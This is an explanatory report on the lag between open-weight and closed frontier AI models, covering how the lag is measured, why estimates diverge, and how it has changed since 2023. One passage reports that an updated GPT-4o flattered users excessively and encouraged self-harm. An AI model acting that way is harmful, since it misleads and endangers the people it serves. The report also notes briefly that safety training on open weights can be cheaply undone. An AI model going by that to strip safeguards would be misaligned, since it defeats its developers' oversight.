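# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail the Frontier, and What the Gap Means for Power

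## What is the open-weight lag, and why do people forecast it?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. Since 2023 the most capable models have generally been closed, and the best open-weight models have matched them some months later. This delay is the open-weight lag. On 3 December 2026 it was about three months on one composite index, and other estimates are longer.

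A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading models, consists of simple connected units, and a weight represents the strength of one connection. During training, the computer repeatedly updates the weights to improve the model's performance (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI places its newest model in the three-trillion-weight class (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The finished weights are data, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware to run it has the model itself and no longer depends on the company that trained it.

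Bengio and colleagues place models on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with several levels of access in between. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only inside one application, then models that outside programs can query through an interface (an API), then models that customers can fine-tune, or train a little further, on the developer's terms. All of these count as closed, because a model is open-weight only if people outside the company can download its weights.

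People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires developers to release the training software and all the training data they can legally share, as well as the weights. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires (*The state of open source AI*, 2026). Fully open models do exist. For example, a Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The distinction matters little for the lag, because running or altering a model requires only the weights. Data and code matter to someone who wants to rebuild the model or find out what went into it.

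### What publication allows and what it rules out

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can host a model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. They can adapt it to a particular task, and they pay only for the computing. The provider cannot change or retire their copy. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has had to withdraw earlier versions of its two most powerful lines because of government directives, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. If the weights had been open, customers who had downloaded them could have kept using those models.

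Publication also removes most of the developer's means of control. Requests to a closed model pass through a service that the developer controls, so the developer can look for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, ban users, and set different rules for different people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass verification. These controls don't work once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch off external filters. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites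 an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Some mistakes also come to light only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which the company cannot withdraw. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and developers cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

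Developers must therefore build any protections into an open-weight model before release. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This approach has some support. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than adding defences after training. But hacking is a hard case for filtering because the skills of attack and defence overlap so much, and Casper and colleagues list it among the abilities for which the value of filtering is still an open question.

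### Who makes the leading models

In late 2026 the leading closed models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable overall. Anyone has been able to download it from the hosting site Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The other main Chinese publishers of weights are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The best American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. Amazon compared it with models including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

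"Open" and "closed" describe individual models, since a company can release both kinds and change its policy from one release to the next. In the research group Epoch AI's model data, OpenAI has both closed models and the downloadable gpt-oss, Google has the closed Gemini models and the downloadable Gemma 4, and Alibaba has some Qwen models that people can download and others that they can only rent.

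### Lag and capability gap

Analysts compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A held-out benchmark has private questions, so that developers cannot train towards them. A single benchmark can mislead. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but scores 35.7 to Claude's 70.2 on Terminal-Bench Science. Many estimates of the lag therefore use an index that combines several benchmarks into one number.

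On a chart of index scores over time, the best closed score so far forms a staircase that steps up whenever someone releases a better closed model. The best open-weight score forms a second staircase, lower and further to the right. From any point on the lower staircase, the vertical distance up to the higher one is the capability gap, in points. The horizontal distance left to where the higher staircase first reached that height is the lag, in days or months. If *C(t)* and *O(t)* are the best closed and best open-weight scores on day *t*, the capability gap is *C(t)* − *O(t)* and the lag is *t* − *s*, where *s* is the first day on which *C(s)* was at least as high as *O(t)*.

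This chart, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), is for 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a capability gap of 31 points. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, which is called the standing lag. The lag at release was 64 days, measured on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. A standing lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so two people who quote different numbers for the same model may have counted to different dates.

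Strictly, the "frontier" is the highest ability that any model has reached by a given date, including models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders can usually test only the public frontier, meaning the best publicly available model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer than the published figure.

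The faster closed models improve, the larger the capability gap that a given lag produces. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points on its own index, or roughly two points per month of lag. If closed models had been improving twice as fast, the same four-month lag would have meant a gap of about 16 points.

Two more terms, training compute and distillation, come up in discussions of why open-weight models improve as fast as they do. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model from January 2026, and about 6.6 × 10²⁵, some eleven times as much, for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually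 stronger, model. It lets a developer learn from a closed model without having its weights.

### Why people want to know it in advance

A measured lag is how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's closed models. For example, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released in January 2025, crossed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. By January 2025, that lag could be measured. Somebody making plans in September 2024 needed to know how long the wait would be, but had to forecast it because R1 did not yet exist.

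The lag gives people who protect computer networks time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities are available without the developer's safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability. It added that this result did not predict whether later open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made that April. A defender deciding what to repair first would want to know whether they will.

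For customers, the lag measures how much capability they give up by choosing an open-weight alternative to the best closed models. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, its customers want open weights for control, whether to run a model on their own hardware or to train it further on their own data, and that some had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider. Open-weight models can also cost less. Across hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But customers may have to accept performance below that of the newest closed models. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4, above the previous generation of closed models (55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Claude Opus 4.8) and well below the current one (80.8 for GPT-6 Astra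 and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5). These are Amazon's own tests of its own model, but they give an idea of what a lag of some months means in practice.

Rival companies have a related interest in the lag. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a firm that cannot spend that much can still build on published weights. How well it can compete depends on how far those weights trail the frontier and whether newer ones are likely to follow.

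Governments want to control dangerous abilities, and many also want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A longer lag helps with the first aim but hinders the second. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, at home or abroad. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. But a country with no frontier developer of its own can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and it gains more from doing so when the model is nearly as good as the best.

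Policy so far reflects both aims. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as their abilities grew. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions.

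### Four sizes of lag

A rough size is enough for most of these decisions, and four cases cover the main possibilities. Near parity means a lag of under three months, a short lag is three to nine months, and a long lag is one to two years. In the fourth case, the lag keeps growing as open models fall further behind closed ones.

The boundaries between these cases are chosen for convenience. Nothing changes for a defender or a customer on the day a lag passes three months, and a lag of ten months falls between two of the cases. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at near parity on the day of its release and had a short lag four weeks later, though the model was the same. The difference between a steady lag and a growing one does matter for forecasting. While the lag is fairly steady, last year's figure is a reasonable first guess at how long today's closed abilities will take to become downloadable.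 If the lag is growing, that guess will be too short, and past measurements alone aren't enough to work out by how much.

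## How is the lag measured, and why do careful estimates disagree?

The lag on day *t* is *t* − *s*, where *s* is the first day on which a closed model matched the best open-weight score of day *t*. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, *s* is 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached 337 points on the index that Raschka used. The lag was therefore 64 days at release and 93 days on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 has since widened the capability gap, but it does not affect the lag, which is still counted from 1 September.

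The lag at release is the better measure of how quickly a developer catches up. The standing lag suits someone choosing a model today, because it includes the time spent waiting for the next open-weight release.

Amazon's Ergo shows how unevenly the lag changes. Its score of 323 is only 14 points below Kimi's, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 323 on 9 June, so Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it and 177 days behind on 3 December. Because the closed frontier rises in steps, an open-weight model can gain several points without shortening its lag, and then one more point can shorten it by months.

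The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways of dealing with the steps. An analyst can count from the closed model just above the open-weight one, as Raschka does, which gives a shorter lag, or from the closed model just below, which gives a longer one. The third way is to fit a smooth trend line to each side's scores and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. Trend lines depend less on individual scores, but they also hide sudden jumps, so a new model that really had caught up would barely change the measured lag.

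### How an index turns many tests into one score

Measuring the lag requires scores on a common scale, which are hard to get. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years or even months because the best models solve nearly everything in them. Different models have also often taken different tests. Analysts therefore use item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational and psychological testing. If two pupils sit different exams that share some questions, their answers to those questions help to show which exam was harder, and so how to compare the pupils. IRT does this for many test-takers and many questions at once.

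CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses one of the simplest versions. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and assumes that

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and *p* is the probability that the model solves the task. *p* is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. CAISI observes only which tasks each model solved, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

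The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the framework behind it, which places models and benchmarks on one scale even when the models have not taken the same tests. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range. Models of very different ability can all score near 0% or near 100%, so such scores are little help in placing a model on the scale.

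Epoch AI collects results from its own tests, outside leaderboards and, mostly for older benchmarks, developers' reports. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. If that still holds, a model 8 points ahead of another has a time horizon about three times as long.

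Raschka's scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes two indexes. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted combination of current tests, which the company replaces as they become too easy for models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general ability across the company's evaluations. Raschka chose the Progress Index to compare models from 2024 to 2026 on a common scale.

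Any such index combines many abilities into one number. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model can do as well in mathematics as a typical 160-point model but score only 155 overall because it is weaker elsewhere. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four separate skills, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI models, so a single scale of difficulty does not make sense. A lag on an overall index is therefore an average over skills, and the lag on any one skill may be very different.

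### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

For the May 2026 estimate, analysts at Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May and did the same three things for each:

1. They picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to that day.
2. They looked back along the closed frontier for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
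3. They counted the days since that date.

Averaging the daily counts gave four months.

Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch AI uses repeated sampling to decide whether a closed model is "not significantly better" than an open-weight one. It draws results at random from its collection of benchmark scores, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index to the new sample. It does this many times to see how much each model's score depends on which results are in the data. It compares the two models within each refit, so a change that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

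Whether an open model has caught up can depend on the rule used. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, had an ECI score of 151.6 (range 148.4 to 159.3). Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5 (range 150.8 to 161.4). By the best estimates, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. The 5% rule would count it as caught up if it scored higher in just one refit out of twenty.

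The rule resolves uncertainty in favor of open-weight models, which shortens the estimated lag considerably. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months. The rule also tends to make the lag look shorter when data on open-weight models are poor. The fewer results a model has, the more its score varies between refits, and the more easily it can come out ahead in 5% of them.

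Epoch AI measured the capability gap by averaging the daily difference between the best open and closed models' scores, so the result does not depend on the 5% rule. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which can be used for a rough check on the lag. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, closed models need about seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9), which is much closer to the six-month estimate than to the four-month one. Six months is therefore the better single guess for early 2026. Four months is more useful to someone who wants to know how soon a match becomes plausible, such as a defender who would rather prepare too early than too late.

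The stricter version is also almost the same calculation as Raschka's, because the last day on which the closed frontier was no better than a given open-weight model comes just before the first day on which it was better. But Epoch AI's figure is an average over nearly five months, including weeks when no new open-weight model arrived and the standing lag grew. Raschka's figures are for single days, one of them a release day, when the lag is shortest.

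In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months since January 2023 and a gap of about 7 points. It compared that gap to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 data. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, and the scale seems to have shifted between the two estimates, so the 7 points of 2025 and the 8 points of 2026 are not directly comparable.

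### Why one model was both two and eight months behind

DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared the model with closed ones on benchmarks it had chosen, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week later, CAISI published its own evaluation, in which V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, then about eight months old.

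CAISI gives its ability estimates on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260. On this scale, every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three, and 400 points multiply them by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold rise in probability, which cannot be right, since a 50% chance cannot become ten times as large.)

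GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

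Benchmark totals make the gap look smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 4.4 times as high. A benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that both nearly always fail, which brings their totals closer together.

CAISI's results for the two closed models and V4 Pro on its nine benchmarks show how estimates of two months and eight months could both come from careful testing:

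| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
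| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro scores within five points of Claude Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, and is ahead on four of those six. Anyone who looked only at these six would conclude, as DeepSeek did, that V4 Pro was about level with a model from February. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by more than 30. DeepSeek's report includes none of these three.

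CAISI's weighting also matters, because it gives five fields equal weight regardless of how many benchmarks each contains. In V4 Pro's results, ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning benchmark, so it counts as much as the three mathematics competitions combined. The three larger models all scored above 90% on every competition, so the mathematics results could only slightly distinguish them.

Critics of CAISI have focused on the same three tests. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated its results on the rest. PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, is CAISI's own private test, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI also scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

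Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI runs the models. On tasks with many steps, a model needs a harness, the program that lets it run commands and see the results. CAISI used a simple harness with a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller ones such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert suspect that simple harnesses make models look weaker than they are. They cite Bun, a large software project that has moved from one programming language to another in changes of a million lines, although benchmarks suggest that current models can't do such conversions.

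The estimated hacking score is a weakness because a whole field rests on it. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 matters less because CAISI scored all the models in the same way. The objection about harnesses could support either side, since better harnesses might help closed models just as much or more. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are close to the closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

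The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI, as an American agency, probably has a political agenda, and that the Intelligence Index shows a fairly constant gap between the two countries while CAISI's evaluation shows a growing one. To guard against the suspicion that it had arranged the result, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

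Outside testing also offers some support, at least on hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 narrow hacking tests. GPT-5 was about eight and a half months older than V4 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about five months older. Brand and Lambert also cite the ECI, on which they see a lag of roughly three to seven months since early 2025, though they think both indexes give an incomplete picture. V4 Pro had no ECI score in Epoch AI's data for May, so the two indexes cannot be compared on this model.

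CAISI was also comparing countries, and compared open-weight models with closed ones only incidentally. This made little difference for V4 Pro, because the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was also open-weight. It matters more over longer periods. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but it found a lag of only three months between open-weight and closed models over nearly the same period. Some of the best open-weight models of those years were American, which shortens the open-weight lag but not the Chinese lag.

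### Public and private tests

Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly were held out. Developers can train towards a public test without meaning to, because its questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones, and warns that its estimate of the gap may be too small as a result.

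The people who run WeirdML, a private test of machine-learning programming, and their colleagues have tried to measure how much the lag differs between public and private benchmarks. They collected results from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. On each, they set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model passed each score to when the first open-weight model did. This gave them about 110 lags, each of which they dated to the release of the open-weight model. In 2026 the lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

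This rule tends to produce longer lags than Raschka's. An open-weight model that makes a large jump can pass several scores at once. Closed models may have reached the highest of these scores only five months earlier but the lower ones eight or nine months earlier, and the average includes all of these lags. Raschka would count only the lag for the model's final score. But this difference affects public and private tests alike, so it does not explain why the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long.

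Several other things could exaggerate the lag measured on private tests. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run the models badly. Two of the groups of private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to much of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the companies that serve closed models have received ARC-AGI questions during testing. Both kinds of access would favour closed models. The private and public tests also differ in content. All three tests that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, so the analysts could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of subject.

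CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware using DeepSeek's recommended settings, so a careless hosting company cannot account for the eight-month lag. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI does not list among its held-out tests, so the secrecy of the tests may explain only part of the lag. The common factor in the three weak results may be that the tasks are unfamiliar or take many steps.

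Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, takes a middle view. He says open-weight models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks, which would be strange if they had merely learned the famous ones. He presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, and he finds the Chinese models less robust in use, for example when they have to keep track of a long text. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to this focus on benchmarks.

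A later test fits the longer estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a September 2026 benchmark that tested reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag in hacking, based on a specialised version of the ECI.

### One model on four scales

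Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. Several analysts then measured its lag on different indices, which makes it a good test of how much the choice matters.

On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Trend lines fitted to the same index gave 2.9 months, so changing only the method roughly doubled the estimate. On a preliminary ECI score, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, and trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

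Raschka's estimate from the Progress Index is 95 days. A small part of the difference from the Intelligence Index estimate comes from the starting date. Raschka counts back from the day the weights became public, which was after 20 July, whereas scaling01 counts from the announcement.

Most of the difference between the Intelligence Index and the ECI comes from what they measure. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3 does well on both. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks, including FrontierMath's mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

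Scaling01 also used models with scores on both indexes to work out a formula for converting between them. Kimi K3's Intelligence Index score implied an ECI of 158.3, but the first measured results gave 155.5. At 14 points a year, the 2.8-point shortfall equals more than two months of progress, but it is within the formula's margin of error, so it could be chance.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth scale, a composite of four tests of coding, research and office work. Kimi K3 showed no lag on this scale, scoring higher than Claude Fable 5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, partly because they find the products built around it better and partly because they do not think benchmarks capture real work very well.

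Cloutier and colleagues also measure the lag differently. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open-weight models took to pass the closed model that began each era. They give two answers for the current era because two models are candidates for having begun it. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

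Estimates of the lag can differ even when they start from the same closed model, because they use different tests. Raschka counts DeepSeek's R1 as matching OpenAI's o1-preview in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues used a composite score for that period, and the January version of R1 scored below o1-preview on it. DeepSeek caught up on that score only with an updated version of R1 in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

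### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Index or tests | Date of estimate | Comparison rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | May 2026 | Daily average since January; open model ahead in at least 5% of refits | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | May 2026 | The same, but open model's best estimate must be higher | 6 months |
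| DeepSeek's technical report | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | April 2026 | Closed models with similar results to V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI | IRT score across five fields | May 2026 | American models with similar results to V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| WeirdML's team and colleagues | Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | Time from first closed to first open model past each score | 4 to 6 months |
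| WeirdML's team and colleagues | Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | The same | 8 to 10 months |
| scaling01 | Intelligence Index | July 2026 | Closed models just above and below Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | ECI (preliminary score) | July 2026 | The same | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Composite of four agent tests | August 2026 | Time to pass an early closed model of the era | 4.8 and 6 months |
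| Raschka | Progress Index | 4 November 2026 | First closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | The same, standing lag | 93 days |

Some of these differences come only from method, not from disagreement about what the models can do. Raschka gets both 64 and 93 days from the same two models and the same scores. Epoch AI gets four or six months from a single set of data, depending on how strict its test for catching up is.

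The lag really does vary by subject. One evaluator, using one procedure, found V4 Pro level with the closed models of early 2026 in competition mathematics but well behind them in abstract reasoning, a contrast that no choice of comparison rule could produce. An index averages over such differences, using weights that determine how much each subject counts. A company that wants a model for routine coding may reasonably care most about the short lags on coding tests. For unfamiliar problems, CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably a better guide than the two months implied by DeepSeek's report.

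The longer lag on private tests is probably real too, though its size is uncertain. CAISI, which ran V4 Pro itself, also found that the model trailed the closed models by much more on the two held-out tests than on most of the public ones. But the estimate of eight to ten months may be too high, because the closed developers had access to some of the questions and the rule tends to count older gaps.

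It is harder to tell from the table whether the lag has changed over time. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months, and the scale of the index seems to have shifted in between. CAISI estimated eight months in May and Raschka estimated three in December, but this doesn't show that open-weight models caught up, because the tests, the rule and the models all differ. Detecting a trend takes a series of estimates that use the same index and rule at different dates.

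## How has the lag changed since 2023?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and open-weight models needed more than a year to match it. Most estimates put the lag since mid-2024 at two to ten months. Whether it has shrunk further since then depends on the index and the kind of task.

### Llama 2 and the long wait for GPT-4

On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion weights. Cloutier and colleagues call it the first open model to approach the frontier. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests, covering school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They set the era's best result on each test to 100, scaled the other results to match, and averaged the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo was itself behind the frontier by then, because OpenAI had released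 GPT-4 four months earlier.

This result is hard to convert into a lag in months because the tests that separate today's models are too hard for those of 2023. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of advanced science questions with four possible answers, so guessing should yield about 25%. Epoch AI measured 25% for Llama 2, 30% for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33% for a version of GPT-4, with a standard error of three points on each of the OpenAI scores. The same problem affects *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which traces the history of the lag using the current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It leaves out Solar Mini, a model from early 2024, because the index ranks that model above Llama 2 and others that were stronger at the time.

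The lag behind GPT-4 is easier to date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI considers DeepSeek-V2 to have caught up after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126, a difference that is not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, took about 16 months, according to TIME's coverage of a report Epoch AI issued that November. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also found that Llama's 405B model took more than a year to catch up on the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML. Because three different sets of tests give similar answers, this is one of the better established lags of the period.

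All these counts start on the day OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. OpenAI had finished training it 218 days earlier, by Cloutier and colleagues' count, so Llama 3.1 405B came out about 23 months after GPT-4's training ended.

### Why Epoch AI found a lag of a year and then of three months

In November 2024 Ben Cottier, the lead researcher on Epoch AI's report, told TIME that the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about a year behind. But Raschka says it trailed by only 71 days at release. In October 2025 Epoch AI judged that the model had been on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

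The figures of 16 months and 71 days can both be right. The first is how long it took for a downloadable model to match GPT-4. The second is the age, when Llama 3.1 405B was released, of the oldest closed model that was as good as Llama, which had surpassed GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama's release on 23 July.

Small differences in score had a large effect on the estimated lag in those years because the top closed models' scores barely rose. On Epoch AI's October 2025 scale, GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-4o 128.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, a rise of four points in fifteen months. Scoring Llama 3.1 405B two points lower could therefore have lengthened its estimated lag by about a year.

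Epoch AI also changed its method between the two reports. For the 2024 report, it compared models one benchmark at a time and found lags ranging from 6 months on GPQA Diamond to 20 months on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. (*Beyond the Binary* gives the report's full range as 5 to 22 months.) The October 2025 figure of three months is based on the ECI and counts a statistical tie as catching up. It is an average for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI's detailed calculation gives 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3.

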